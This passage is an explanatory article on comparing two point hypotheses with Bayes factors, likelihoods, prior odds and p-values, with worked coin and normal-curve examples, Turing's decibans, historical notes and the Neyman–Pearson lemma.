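# Bayes factors and prior odds in choosing between two point hypotheses

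## Hypotheses, likelihoods, odds and p-values

In statistics, comparing two hypotheses means asking how far the observed data should shift belief from one towards the other. Statisticians have two main ways to measure this. The p-value measures how badly the data fit a single hypothesis, while the Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. These numbers can disagree, sometimes greatly, even in the simplest case, where each hypothesis specifies the probability of every possible result.

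Suppose that someone tosses a coin five times and gets five heads. Perhaps the coin is fair and the run was luck. Perhaps it has heads on both sides. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, work through this pair of explanations, and what makes it a good pair is that each one gives a probability to every result, including the results that did not occur. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of five tosses with probability 1/32, or about 0.031. A two-headed coin produces five heads with probability 1 and anything else with probability 0. If we only count the heads, the two hypotheses look like this:

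| Heads in five tosses | Fair coin | Two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1 |

The hypothesis under test is conventionally called the null hypothesis, H0, and the one it is compared with is called the alternative hypothesis, H1. Here H0 is that the coin is fair, and H1 is that it has two heads.

### Point and composite hypotheses

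We can work out the probability of a result from either column of the table without supplying any further numbers. A hypothesis that is complete in this way is a *point hypothesis*. Most textbooks say "simple", the word that Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, used for a hypothesis with a "completely specified probability law". If a hypothesis gives the general form of the law but leaves some of its numbers open, it is *composite*. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions and call it simple if the set has exactly one member. This definition also explains the word "point", since a point hypothesis picks out a single location on a map of all possible distributions of the data.

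"This coin is biased" is a composite hypothesis because it covers many possible biases. Five heads in a row have probability 0.078 if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and 0.59 if it lands heads 90% of the time. The hypothesis gives five heads a single probability only when somebody decides how much weight each possible bias deserves. Aust and colleagues assign such weights for a third explanation of the five heads, that the person tossing the coin always starts with heads facing up, which makes heads very slightly more probable. They cluster the weights tightly around a heads probability of 0.515, which gives five heads a probability of about 0.036, barely different from the fair coin's 0.031.

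It is easy to hear "point hypothesis" and think of a hypothesis that predicts a single result. The two-headed coin happens to do that, but the fair coin allows every count from none to five and is just as much a point hypothesis. The same goes for measurements on a continuous scale, where the usual example is the *normal curve*, the symmetrical bell shape that errors of measurement often follow. Two numbers fix the whole curve: its centre, μ, and its *standard deviation*, σ, which measures its width. The height of the curve at a value x is

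f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

About 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the centre, about 95% within two and about 99.7% within three. Physicists often call a standard deviation a "sigma", after the Greek letter σ, so a reading 1.7 standard deviations from the centre is a "1.7 sigma" result. The curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1 is the *standard normal*.

The hypothesis that a reading comes from the standard normal is a point hypothesis because it fixes the height of the curve at every value, even though readings of −2, 0.3 and 1.7 are all quite possible under it. Neyman and Pearson use this case. The hypothesis is simple if the centre and width are both fixed, and composite if the centre is fixed but the width can take any value. They note that "Student's" original problem, the one behind the t-test, was composite in this way. A point hypothesis can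 allow any amount of scatter in the results, as long as it specifies that amount exactly.

The height of the curve is a probability *density*, not a probability. The chance that a reading equals exactly 1.7 is zero under any bell curve, but multiplying the height by the width of a small interval gives the chance of landing in that interval. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 4 units high at its centre. D'Agostini (2016) explains in *The Waves and the Sigmas* that the heights can still be used in place of probabilities to compare two hypotheses on the same reading, because the interval's width multiplies both heights and cancels in their ratio.

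### Likelihood

In the earlier table of coin tosses, each column holds one hypothesis fixed and lists the probabilities of the possible results, which add up to 1. Each row holds one result fixed and lists the *likelihoods* of the hypotheses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability, or probability density, that it gives to the observed data. After five heads, the fair coin has a likelihood of 0.031 and the two-headed coin a likelihood of 1. A presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science summarizes the difference: "Probability attaches to possible results; likelihood attaches to hypotheses."

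The likelihood of a hypothesis is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. One sign of this is that the likelihoods in a row don't have to add up to 1 (they add up to 1.031 for five heads and 0.313 for three heads). A better reason is that people who see the same five heads, and so have the same two likelihoods, 0.031 and 1, can sensibly believe different things about the coin. Someone who got it as change in a shop will probably still think it was a lucky run, because two-headed coins hardly ever turn up in change, but someone who borrowed it from a conjuror will not.

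The statistician Ronald Fisher chose the word "likelihood" to distinguish it from probability, after having confused the two himself. In a 1912 paper, written as an undergraduate, he proposed choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and called them the "most probable" values. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, follows the slow correction of this mistake over the next ten years. In *On the mathematical foundations of theoretical statistics*, Fisher (1922) cleared up the confusion and admitted his error. He wrote that if one value of an unknown quantity would yield the observed result three times as often as another value, it has three times the likelihood, but this does not show how probable either value is.

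Fisher also gave an argument for keeping likelihood and probability separate. If we treat a ratio of likelihoods as a ratio of probabilities, then after five heads we call the two-headed coin 32 times as probable as the fair one. This assumes that the two were equally probable before the tosses, as if we had drawn the coin from a bag in which half the coins had two heads, and we have no evidence for that. The result also depends on how we list the hypotheses. We could split the two-headed hypothesis into two, one for coins from a novelty factory and one for coins made at home by gluing halves together. Both predict five heads equally well. If every hypothesis on the list starts out equally probable, the two-headed coin is now 64 times as probable as the fair one, although we have learned nothing new about the coin.

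Fisher considered this a decisive objection to assigning probabilities to hypotheses in this way. A more modest conclusion is that likelihoods alone cannot give such probabilities, and anyone who wants them must also use prior probabilities for the hypotheses, which come from outside the data.

### Odds

That something is easiest to express as *odds*. The odds on a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

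odds = P / (1 − P), and going back, P = odds / (1 + odds).

A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 75% to odds of 3 to 1. D'Agostini also converts odds of 10,000 to 1 to a probability of 99.99%, and a probability of 13% to odds of about 1 to 7. Probabilities near certainty are much easier to read as odds, since 99.99% and 99.9999% look alike while 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 do not.

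The odds of H1 against H0 are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H0. The *prior odds* are the odds before the data come in, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. The odds involve only these two hypotheses, whose probabilities need not add up to 1. If someone thinks a coin is three times as likely to be two-headed as fair, the probability that it is two-headed is 75% only if it must be one or the other. If another possibility is that the tosser has a knack for heads, both probabilities could be much lower while the odds between them stayed at 3 to 1.

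### Test statistics and p-values

The p-value comes from a different tradition, in which only H0 has to be specified. Researchers use it to judge whether the data would be surprising if H0 were true. The probability of the exact result can't show this, because every result is improbable when described in enough detail. Any exact sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin, even an ordinary-looking one, has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, and Neyman and Pearson point out that any exact value of a continuous measurement has probability zero. Researchers therefore rank results from ordinary to extreme using a *test statistic*, a number computed from the data, such as the count of heads or the distance of a reading from the centre of the curve. The *p-value* is the probability, if H0 is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed.

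If the test statistic is the number of heads and higher counts are more extreme, five heads out of five have a p-value of 0.031. This equals the likelihood of the fair coin only because no result is more extreme. Aust and colleagues show that the two values differ for four heads and one tail, where the probability of the count is 0.156 and the p-value is 0.156 + 0.031, or about 0.19. The tail also rules out the two-headed coin (H1), but this doesn't affect the p-value because H1 plays no part in the calculation.

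For a continuous case, let H0 be the standard normal and let the reading be x = 1.7. If large readings in either direction count as extreme, the test statistic is the distance from 0 and the p-value is the area under the curve beyond 1.7 on the right plus the area beyond −1.7 on the left. Each of these tails has an area of about 0.045, so the *two-sided* p-value is about 0.09. If only high readings count as extreme, we keep the right-hand tail alone and the *one-sided* p-value is 0.045. Both are correct answers, to slightly different questions, and a bare "1.7 sigma" leaves it open which of them the writer has in mind. (D'Agostini, discussing a gravitational-wave candidate with a significance of 1.7 sigma, quotes 0.045, the one-sided figure.)

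The height of the standard normal curve at 1.7 is 0.094, which is close to the two-sided p-value of 0.089 only by coincidence. At the centre of the curve the height is 0.40 and the p-value is 1, and at three sigma the height is 0.0044 and the p-value is 0.0027. The height is the likelihood of H0 and depends only on the observed reading, while the p-value adds up the chances of readings that did not occur.

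Neyman and Pearson mention an older dispute about whether tests of this sort can work. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand thought they could never give reliable results, and Émile Borel replied that they could if the feature of the data being tested was in some way remarkable. The choice of feature matters because a different test statistic can rank the same results differently and so give a different p-value.

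### What a p-value is not

Scientists misread p-values so often that in 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a formal statement on them, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* sets out six principles. The second, which people most often get wrong, is that a p-value is neither the chance that the hypothesis under study is correct nor the chance that luck alone produced the data. A p-value of 0.09 for the reading of 1.7 therefore does not mean that H0, the standard normal, has a 9% chance of being the right curve. We assumed that H0 was true to calculate the p-value, so the p-value cannot also be the probability of H0.

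The fifth principle is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, because even a trivial effect yields a tiny p-value if the sample is large enough. The sixth is that a p-value is not a good measure of evidence by itself. A value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against H0, and a large value is not evidence for H0, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better.

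The statement does leave p-values one positive use, indicating how incompatible the data are with a specified model. D'Agostini thinks even this concedes too much. If a model can produce a value, then that value is compatible with the model, however far out in the tail it lies, and a standard normal can produce a reading of 1.7 or even 5. This seems logically right, but anyone who gets a reading of 5 will still be uneasy about the standard normal, surely in part because they can think of other distributions that would produce a 5 more readily.

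Wasserstein and Lazar say that the group left alternative hypotheses out of the statement to keep it reasonably simple, and that not everyone agreed with the omission. Suppose the alternative is also a point hypothesis. Under H0 the reading comes from a standard normal distribution, and under H1 it comes from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 2. The reading is 1.7. The two-sided p-value is 0.09 under H0 and 0.76 under H1, and the probability density at 1.7 is 0.094 under H0 and 0.381 under H1. Someone may also have had an opinion about the odds before taking the reading. Which of these numbers should we use to choose between the hypotheses?

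## How the Bayes factor is computed and combined with prior odds

Anyone who is willing to put odds on the two hypotheses before taking the reading can answer this with *Bayes' theorem*, a rule of probability that takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. The theorem converts the probability of the data under a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis in the light of the data. Write D for the data, and read the vertical bar in P(D | H1) as "given", so that P(D | H1) is the probability of the data if H1 is true. For our two hypotheses the theorem gives

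P(H1 | D) = P(D | H1) × P(H1) / P(D)

P(H0 | D) = P(D | H0) × P(H0) / P(D)

and dividing the upper line by the lower gives

P(H1 | D) / P(H0 | D) = [P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)] × [P(H1) / P(H0)],

or, in words, posterior odds = B10 × prior odds. The *Bayes factor*, B10, is the ratio of likelihoods in the first bracket. H1 is on top, so values above 1 favour H1 and values below 1 favour H0.

The probability of the data, P(D), is the same in both lines, so it cancels. This is convenient because P(D) is an average over every hypothesis that might explain the data, including any that nobody has thought of. To calculate it for five heads, we would need to know how often people get five heads by luck, trickery or any other means.

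For the reading of 1.7, the density was 0.381 under H1 (the normal curve with mean 2) and 0.094 under H0 (the standard normal), so their ratio, B10, is about 4.1. Someone who started with even odds should now favour H1 by about 4 to 1. Someone who thought H1 a tenth as probable as H0 should still favour H0, by about 2.5 to 1. The calculation doesn't use the two p-values, 0.09 and 0.76.

These two people end up with different odds, but both multiplied their prior odds by 4.1. Kass and Raftery (1995), in the widely used review *Bayes Factors*, argue that because the data transform every prior opinion in the same way, the transformation itself represents the evidence the data provide.

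### Coins

When the possible results are discrete, we can read the Bayes factor off a table of probabilities. Five heads in five tosses has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/32 if it is fair, so B10 is 32. If one coin in a million in circulation had two heads, this result would raise the odds that a coin from a shop is two-headed from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:31,000. If the odds for a conjuror's coin started even, they would rise to 32:1, a probability of about 97%.

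If the fifth toss lands tails instead, the two-headed coin has a likelihood of zero, so B10 and the posterior odds are also zero, however high the prior odds were. D'Agostini (2004), in *From Observations to Hypotheses*, treats this as the only strict sense in which data can falsify a hypothesis, and notes that scientists rarely encounter it because zero is "a very committing value". No sequence of tosses can rule out the fair coin in this way, although twenty heads in a row multiply the odds on the two-headed coin by about a million.

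The Bayes factor is very different when the alternative is a tosser who always starts with heads facing up. Aust and colleagues find that five heads favour this explanation over a fair toss by only 1.17 to 1. The data, H0 and the p-value of 0.031 are the same as before, but there is now almost no evidence against the fair toss because this alternative makes nearly the same predictions. It makes no sense to ask how strongly five heads count against a fair coin without specifying an alternative.

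The Bayes factor is the same whether we use the probability of the exact sequence of tosses or the probability of the number of heads. Four heads and a tail can come in five orders, so under both hypotheses the count is five times as probable as any one of those sequences. The five cancels just as P(D) did, so we need the likelihoods only up to a common multiplier.

### Continuous measurements

With continuous measurements, the common multiplier is the width of the interval around the reading. Suppose that the instrument rounds to two decimal places, so that "1.70" means a value between 1.695 and 1.705. This interval has a probability of about 0.094 × 0.01 = 0.00094 under H0 and 0.381 × 0.01 = 0.00381 under H1. A more precise instrument would make both probabilities smaller, but their ratio would stay at 4.1:

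B10 = (f1(x) × width) / (f0(x) × width) = f1(x) / f0(x).

Changing units, say from metres to millimetres, likewise divides both densities by a thousand and leaves the ratio unchanged. The argument requires an interval narrow enough that the curves are roughly flat across it. If the instrument rounded to whole numbers and showed 2, the probabilities of a value between 1.5 and 2.5 would be 0.061 and 0.383, a ratio of 6.3, whereas the ratio of the densities at 2 is 7.4. With data this coarse, it is better to use the interval probabilities.

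The curves can differ in shape and width. In an example of D'Agostini's, someone picks one of three random number generators, and it produces the number 3. The problem is to infer which generator they picked.

| Generator | Distribution | Density at 3 | Posterior probability from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.0044 | 2.3% |
| Wide normal | mean 3, standard deviation 5 | 0.080 | 41% |
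| Exponential | density e^(−x/2)/2 for positive x, mean 2 | 0.112 | 57% |

The Bayes factors are 18 for the wide normal against the standard normal, 25 for the exponential against the standard normal, and 1.4 for the exponential against the wide normal. The exponential has a higher density at the observed value, 3, than the wide normal does, even though the wide normal is centred there, because the wide normal spreads its probability more thinly. About a third of the wide normal's probability lies below −2 or above 8, while 92% of the exponential's lies between 0 and 5.

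We get the last column by multiplying each density by its prior probability and dividing each product by the sum of all three. This works here because the three generators are the only candidates. The result also depends on the priors. If the person picking uses the standard normal 98 times in 100 and each of the others once, the probability that the same number 3 came from the standard normal is 69%.

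D'Agostini compares these results with p-values. The p-value under the standard normal is 0.13% for one tail or 0.27% for both, and physicists often take such figures to mean that the hypothesis is "excluded" at 99.87% or 99.7% confidence. With equal priors, however, the hypothesis has a probability of 2.3%, roughly ten to twenty times the p-value. The p-value is also little help in choosing between the other two generators, whereas the Bayes factor of 1.4 gives slight evidence that we can combine with other evidence later.

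### Weight of evidence

If two observations are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities, so the Bayes factor for both is the product of their separate Bayes factors. In the coin example, each head has a Bayes factor of 1/0.5 = 2 in favour of the two-headed coin, so five heads have a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. We can also update one toss at a time, using the posterior odds after each toss as the prior odds for the next. If we start from even odds, the odds after each head are 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally the same 32.

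Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a manuscript that Alan Turing wrote as a codebreaker in the Second World War and that Britain kept secret until long after his death, shows how to combine different kinds of evidence. A man has died, and the theory is that he died of heart failure, as one man in five does. (Turing made up the statistics and says that they are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".) The prior odds are therefore 1 to 4. We know three things about the man:

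| Evidence | If heart failure | If another cause | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |

The factors multiply to 64, and 64 × 1/4 gives posterior odds of 16 to 1 on heart failure.

Multiplying long lists of factors by hand is tedious, so Turing took logarithms, which turn the products into sums. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the *weight of evidence*. With logarithms to base 10 its unit is the *ban*, and a tenth of a ban is a *deciban*, by analogy with the decibel:

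weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log10(B10).

The weight is positive for evidence favoring H1, negative for evidence favoring H0, and zero when the Bayes factor is 1. The prior odds are expressed on the same scale. In Turing's example the prior odds are −6.0 decibans and the three pieces of evidence add 18.1, so the posterior odds are 12.1 decibans, which is 16 to 1 again.

A Bayes factor of 10 is 10 decibans and a factor of 100 is 20. Factors of 2, 5 and 20 are very nearly 3, 7 and 13 decibans. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, explains that the unit's name comes from the town of Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for a codebreaking process called Banburismus. One deciban changes even odds to about 5 to 4. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest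 change in the weight of evidence that people can perceive directly. According to D'Agostini, the team at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, considered 17 decibans, a factor of about 50, enough to be reasonably confident that they had found the day's Enigma key.

Turing also applied the method to the Vigenère cipher, in which letters at regular intervals in a message share one secret shift of the alphabet. He tested a candidate shift by undoing it and examining the resulting letters. The right shift should give letters with the frequencies of ordinary English, and a wrong one should give more or less random letters. For one set of letters sharing a shift, the key letter B produced C, Q, W, three S's, O, A and V. The S's, O and A raised the score for B, but Q is so rare in English (2 letters in a count of 1,000) that it alone lowered the score by 26 half-decibans. The total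 was −17 half-decibans, a factor of about 1/7. Each of the 26 possible key letters starts at odds of 1 to 25, so the odds on B fell to about 1 to 180.

Adding decibans this way requires the observations to be independent under both H1 and H0. Turing says so in the heart failure example, and admits that treating the letters of a cipher as independent is only a useful approximation. If the observations are not independent, we must calculate the factor for the second given the first. In the extreme case, two friends describe the same five tosses, which are worth 15 decibans. Once we believe the first friend, the second friend's account is certain under both hypotheses and adds zero decibans, so adding another 15 would count the same evidence twice. Good points out in *Weight of Evidence* that simple addition usually also requires both hypotheses to be point hypotheses. With a composite hypothesis,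 we learn about the free parameters from early observations, which changes the probabilities of later ones.

Kass and Raftery also interpret the weight of evidence as the difference between two total scores, one for each hypothesis. To score a hypothesis, we use it to forecast each observation in advance, take the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and add up these logarithms. This interpretation works even if neither hypothesis is true, since we are only comparing how well they predict.

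### How quickly two hypotheses separate

A single observation can easily favour the wrong hypothesis, so anyone planning an experiment will want to know the average weight of evidence per observation. Good uses the example of a die that may be loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six has a factor of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 in favour of loading, or about 3 decibans, and any other result has a factor of (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5, or about −1 deciban. If the die really is loaded, the average is

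(1/3) × 3.01 − (2/3) × 0.97 = 0.36 decibans per throw,

so we should expect to need about 56 throws to reach 20 decibans. If it is fair, the average is 0.31 decibans per throw in the other direction, and 20 decibans in favour of a fair die take about 65 throws. In general, if H1 is true and gives the possible results probabilities p1, p2 and so on, while H0 gives them q1, q2 and so on, the average is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the results. Statisticians now usually call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

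The averages differ enormously from one pair of hypotheses to another:

| True hypothesis, H1 | Rival, H0 | Decibans per observation | Observations to average 20 decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve with mean 2, standard deviation 1 | Standard normal | 8.7 | 2 or 3 |
| Two-headed coin | Fair coin | 3.0 | 7 |
| Loaded die | Fair die | 0.36 | 56 |
| Normal curve with mean 0.2, standard deviation 1 | Standard normal | 0.087 | 230 |
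| Coin with 51.5% heads | Fair coin | 0.002 | about 10,000 |

For two normal curves of the same width, the average is proportional to the square of the distance between their centres, so if the centres are ten times closer, evidence accumulates a hundred times more slowly. The last row shows why we learned so little from five heads about the tosser who starts with heads facing up.

Turing showed that the average weight of evidence in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative, and is zero only when the two hypotheses give every possible result the same probability. This follows from another of his results, that the average Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. If the die is fair, for instance, a six doubles the odds on loading and any other result multiplies them by 4/5, so the average factor in favour of loading is (1/6) × 2 + (5/6) × (4/5) = 1. The average logarithm of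 a varying quantity is lower than the logarithm of its average, so the average logarithm of the factor for a false hypothesis is below log 1, which is zero. The average weight of evidence for the true hypothesis is the negative of this, so it is above zero. This is a good reason to judge an experiment by the average weight of evidence and not by the average factor.

Turing used the average weight to judge in advance whether Banburismus would be worthwhile, and he also looked at how much the weight varies. If the weight is normally distributed, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. An experiment that averages 20 decibans for the truth then has a standard deviation of about 13, and about one in fifteen such experiments will favour the false hypothesis. Good calls the variation "disconcertingly large". In our running example, 16% of readings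 from the curve centred on 2 fall below 1, where the two curves cross, and so favour the standard normal.

### History

People compared likelihoods long before anyone used the term "Bayes factor". Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the likelihood ratio back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote about "weight of evidence" in 1878, although Good thought Peirce had defined it incorrectly.

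The odds form of Bayes' theorem is more recent. It comes from Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who published three papers on probability and scientific inference between 1919 and 1923. They were responding to a result of the philosopher C. D. Broad. Suppose a population has n members, and we consider every number of members with some property, from 0 to n, equally probable. If we examine m members and all of them have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is only (m + 1)/(n + 1). After checking 1,000 apple trees out of a million and finding apples on all of them, we could be only about 0.1% sure that all million bear apples. Jeffreys later called this preposterous. He and Wrinch solved the problem by giving the general law its own prior probability, which does not shrink as the population grows. In their 1921 paper, they then used the odds form to describe how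 observations change the probability of a law.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane applied a similar scheme to a numerical example in a paper he presented in 1931. Two genes in a species of primrose lie on different chromosomes with prior probability 11/12, in which case 50% of the offspring show new combinations of the two traits. Otherwise they lie on the same chromosome, and the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Haldane considered a family of 400 seedlings with 160 new combinations. Averaged over the possible rates, this result is about 390 times as probable if the genes share a chromosome as if they do not. The odds on a shared chromosome therefore rise from 1:11 to about 35:1, which matches Haldane's figure of 0.028 for the probability of separate chromosomes. Etz and Wagenmakers believe that Haldane's work may have inspired Jeffreys to turn his own ideas into working tests.

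Jeffreys published the first of those tests a few years later, in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935). He complained that researchers call a difference significant when it exceeds "a certain rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error" (the standard deviation of an estimate), and looked for a better criterion in probability theory. He gave "no difference" and "some difference" a prior probability of one half each, so the Bayes factor, which he later called K, equaled the posterior odds. He also explained that with unequal priors this number is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and that we may demand a larger one if the difference seemed unlikely to begin with. Jeffreys put the null hypothesis in the numerator, so K is 1/B10.

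Turing apparently reached the same idea independently in 1940 or 1941 and called the ratio the "factor". When Good told him it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, he replied, "I suppose so." Good later added the word "Bayes". Some writers have therefore credited Turing with inventing the Bayes factor, a claim that Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* rejects as "flat-out wrong". Turing's wartime work mostly compared point hypotheses, for which the factor is the old likelihood ratio. Jeffreys's tests were new in comparing a point hypothesis with a composite one, as in Haldane's primroses.

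### Verbal scales

Jeffreys suggested a scale of verbal labels for judging whether a Bayes factor, such as 4.1, is large. Kass and Raftery shortened it by merging two of its categories, then proposed a scale of their own.

| Jeffreys, as shortened: B10 | Label | Kass and Raftery: B10 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
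| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Decisive | Over 150 | Very strong |

The reading of 1.7 is "substantial" evidence on Jeffreys's scale and "positive" on the other. The five heads are "strong" evidence for a two-headed coin on both scales, but not worth mentioning as evidence for the heads-up tosser. A Bayes factor of 15 is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale and only "positive" on the other.

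Both sets of boundaries are conventions and don't follow from probability theory. Jeffreys's are half a unit apart in the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery's are rounded values of twice the natural logarithm, a scale that statisticians already used for other tests. Kass and Raftery call the labels a "rough descriptive statement about standards of evidence in scientific investigation", not a calibration of the Bayes factor. Jeffreys thought that an error of a factor of 3 would seldom matter much, though it can move a result from one category to the next.

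The statistician Richard Royall proposed 8 as a less arbitrary benchmark, using the example of an urn that contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones. Drawing three white balls in a row, with replacement, gives a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in favour of the all-white urn, which Royall considered fairly strong evidence. Zamani (2024), in *Measuring Statistical Evidence*, sees no sound justification for the number and doubts that any universal scale of evidence is possible. The urn gives people something concrete to compare a Bayes factor with, but how strong they find the evidence from three white balls is still subjective.

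The labels also describe the strength of the evidence, not the posterior odds. A Bayes factor of 100, which Jeffreys called decisive, turns prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into posterior odds of only 1 to 10. Kass and Raftery mention an argument that forensic evidence alone should count as conclusive in a criminal trial only if it brings the posterior odds on guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. Someone who starts at even odds would then need a Bayes factor of 1,000, and someone who starts at 1 to 1,000 would need a factor of a million.

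## Why the likelihood ratio is said to be the right statistic

Bayes' theorem produces the Bayes factor in one line of algebra, but it requires prior odds, and many statisticians refuse to put odds on hypotheses. Most of them still arrive at the same ratio when comparing two point hypotheses, and they usually call it the *likelihood ratio*. Several independent arguments lead to it, and someone who rejects the premises of one may well accept those of another.

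### The argument from Bayes' theorem

This argument has three premises:

- We can express our opinion about H0 and H1 as odds.
- When data come in, we revise the odds by Bayes' theorem.
- Each hypothesis gives the observed data a definite probability.

The data therefore change the odds only through B10, so two data sets with the same B10 have the same effect, however different they look. D'Agostini stresses that this also makes the probabilities of results that did not occur irrelevant.

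Suppose someone tosses a coin until the third head, which comes on the twelfth toss. H0 is that the coin is fair, and H1 is that it lands heads a quarter of the time. The sequence has probability 0.25³ × 0.75⁹ under H1 and 0.5¹² under H0, so B10 is 4.8. It would be the same if the tosser had planned exactly twelve tosses, because the plan only affects how many sequences count as the same result, and that number cancels in the ratio. The p-value depends on the plan. It is the chance of three heads or fewer if the tosser planned twelve tosses, which is 0.073, and the chance of needing twelve tosses or more if the tosser planned to stop at the third head, which is 0.033. With the customary cut-off of 0.05, we would reject the fair coin under the plan to stop at the third head but not under the plan to toss twelve times, although the tosses are identical.

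Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, retell John Pratt's story about the same oddity. A statistician calculates a p-value from the voltages of some electron tubes, then notices that the engineer's voltmeter only reads up to 10. No tube reached 10, but the p-value needs recalculating because a higher voltage would have shown up as 10. The engineer mentions a second meter for high voltages, so the statistician decides the original p-value can stand. The next day the engineer finds that the second meter was broken, and the statistician asks for a new analysis. The likelihoods of the observed voltages, and therefore their ratio, are the same whether or not the second meter worked.

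People who reject this argument usually reject its first premise. In their view a coin is either fair or not, and a probability describes how often something happens, so a hypothesis cannot have one.

### Sufficiency

We can avoid prior odds by asking how far we can condense the data without losing information relevant to the choice. A statistic is *sufficient* for choosing between H0 and H1 if, given its value, the data have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. For example, the number of heads is sufficient for choosing between two values of a coin's bias because, whichever value is correct, every order of the same heads and tails is equally probable.

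The likelihood ratio is always sufficient. Consider all the results that share some value r of the ratio. For each of them f1(x) = r × f0(x), so the probability of x within this group under H1 is

r f0(x) / Σ r f0 = f0(x) / Σ f0,

where the sums run over the group. The r cancels, and what remains is the probability of x within the group under H0. Once we know the ratio, we could throw away the data and replace them with random numbers from this common distribution, and nobody choosing between H0 and H1 would be worse off.

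We also can't condense the data further than B10 without losing information about which hypothesis is true. If some other statistic t is sufficient, the remaining details of the data have the same probability given t under both hypotheses and cancel from the ratio, so anyone who knows t can work out B10. The two-sided test statistic, the distance from 0, is not sufficient. In our running example, where H0 is the standard normal and H1 is the normal curve with mean 2, readings of 1.7 and −1.7 are equally far from 0 and have the same p-value of 0.09, but B10 is 4.1 for the first and about 1/220 for the second.

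To draw a conclusion about evidence, we also need the *sufficiency principle*, which is that two results of an experiment provide the same evidence if they share the value of a sufficient statistic. Very few people dispute this principle, but the argument does not show that B10 itself is the right scale, because its square and logarithm are also sufficient. The argument also applies only to the two hypotheses being compared. If we suspected the tosser of alternating heads and tails, for example, the order of the tosses would matter.

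The principle also does not cover results from different experiments, such as the two plans for tossing the coin. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum added the *conditionality principle*, that if we flip a coin to decide which of two experiments to run, the evidence depends only on the one we ran. He proved that the two principles together imply the *likelihood principle*, that data with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence. The plan for the tosses would then not matter, even to someone with no prior odds. As Chugg and colleagues explain, the theorem was controversial because many frequentists (statisticians who interpret probability as long-run frequency) found both premises plausible, but their usual methods violate the conclusion. Some have since disputed the proof, and Birnbaum later gave up the likelihood principle.

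### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson wanted a good rule for deciding between H0 and H1, not a measure of evidence. They define a test as a list of the results for which we will reject H0. The probability of rejecting H0 is the *false-alarm rate*, α, if H0 is true, and the *power* of the test if H1 is true. They assume that we must decide one way or the other, that we should judge a rule by its false-alarm rate and power, and that we should fix α first and then get as much power as we can. Their lemma is that the best rule rejects H0 when B10 is at least some number c, chosen to give the α we want.

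For the proof, let R be the set of results with f1(x) ≥ c f0(x), and let S be the rejection set of any other test whose false-alarm rate is no higher than R's. Results in both sets add equally to the two tests' power, so we only need to compare the results in only R with those in only S. Write P0 and P1 for probabilities under the two hypotheses.

1. In R alone, f1 is at least c times f0, so P1(R alone) ≥ c P0(R alone).
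2. The false-alarm rate of S is no higher than that of R, so c P0(R alone) ≥ c P0(S alone).
3. In S alone, f1 is less than c times f0, so c P0(S alone) ≥ P1(S alone).

Reading down the list, P1(R alone) ≥ P1(S alone), so R has at least as much power as S.

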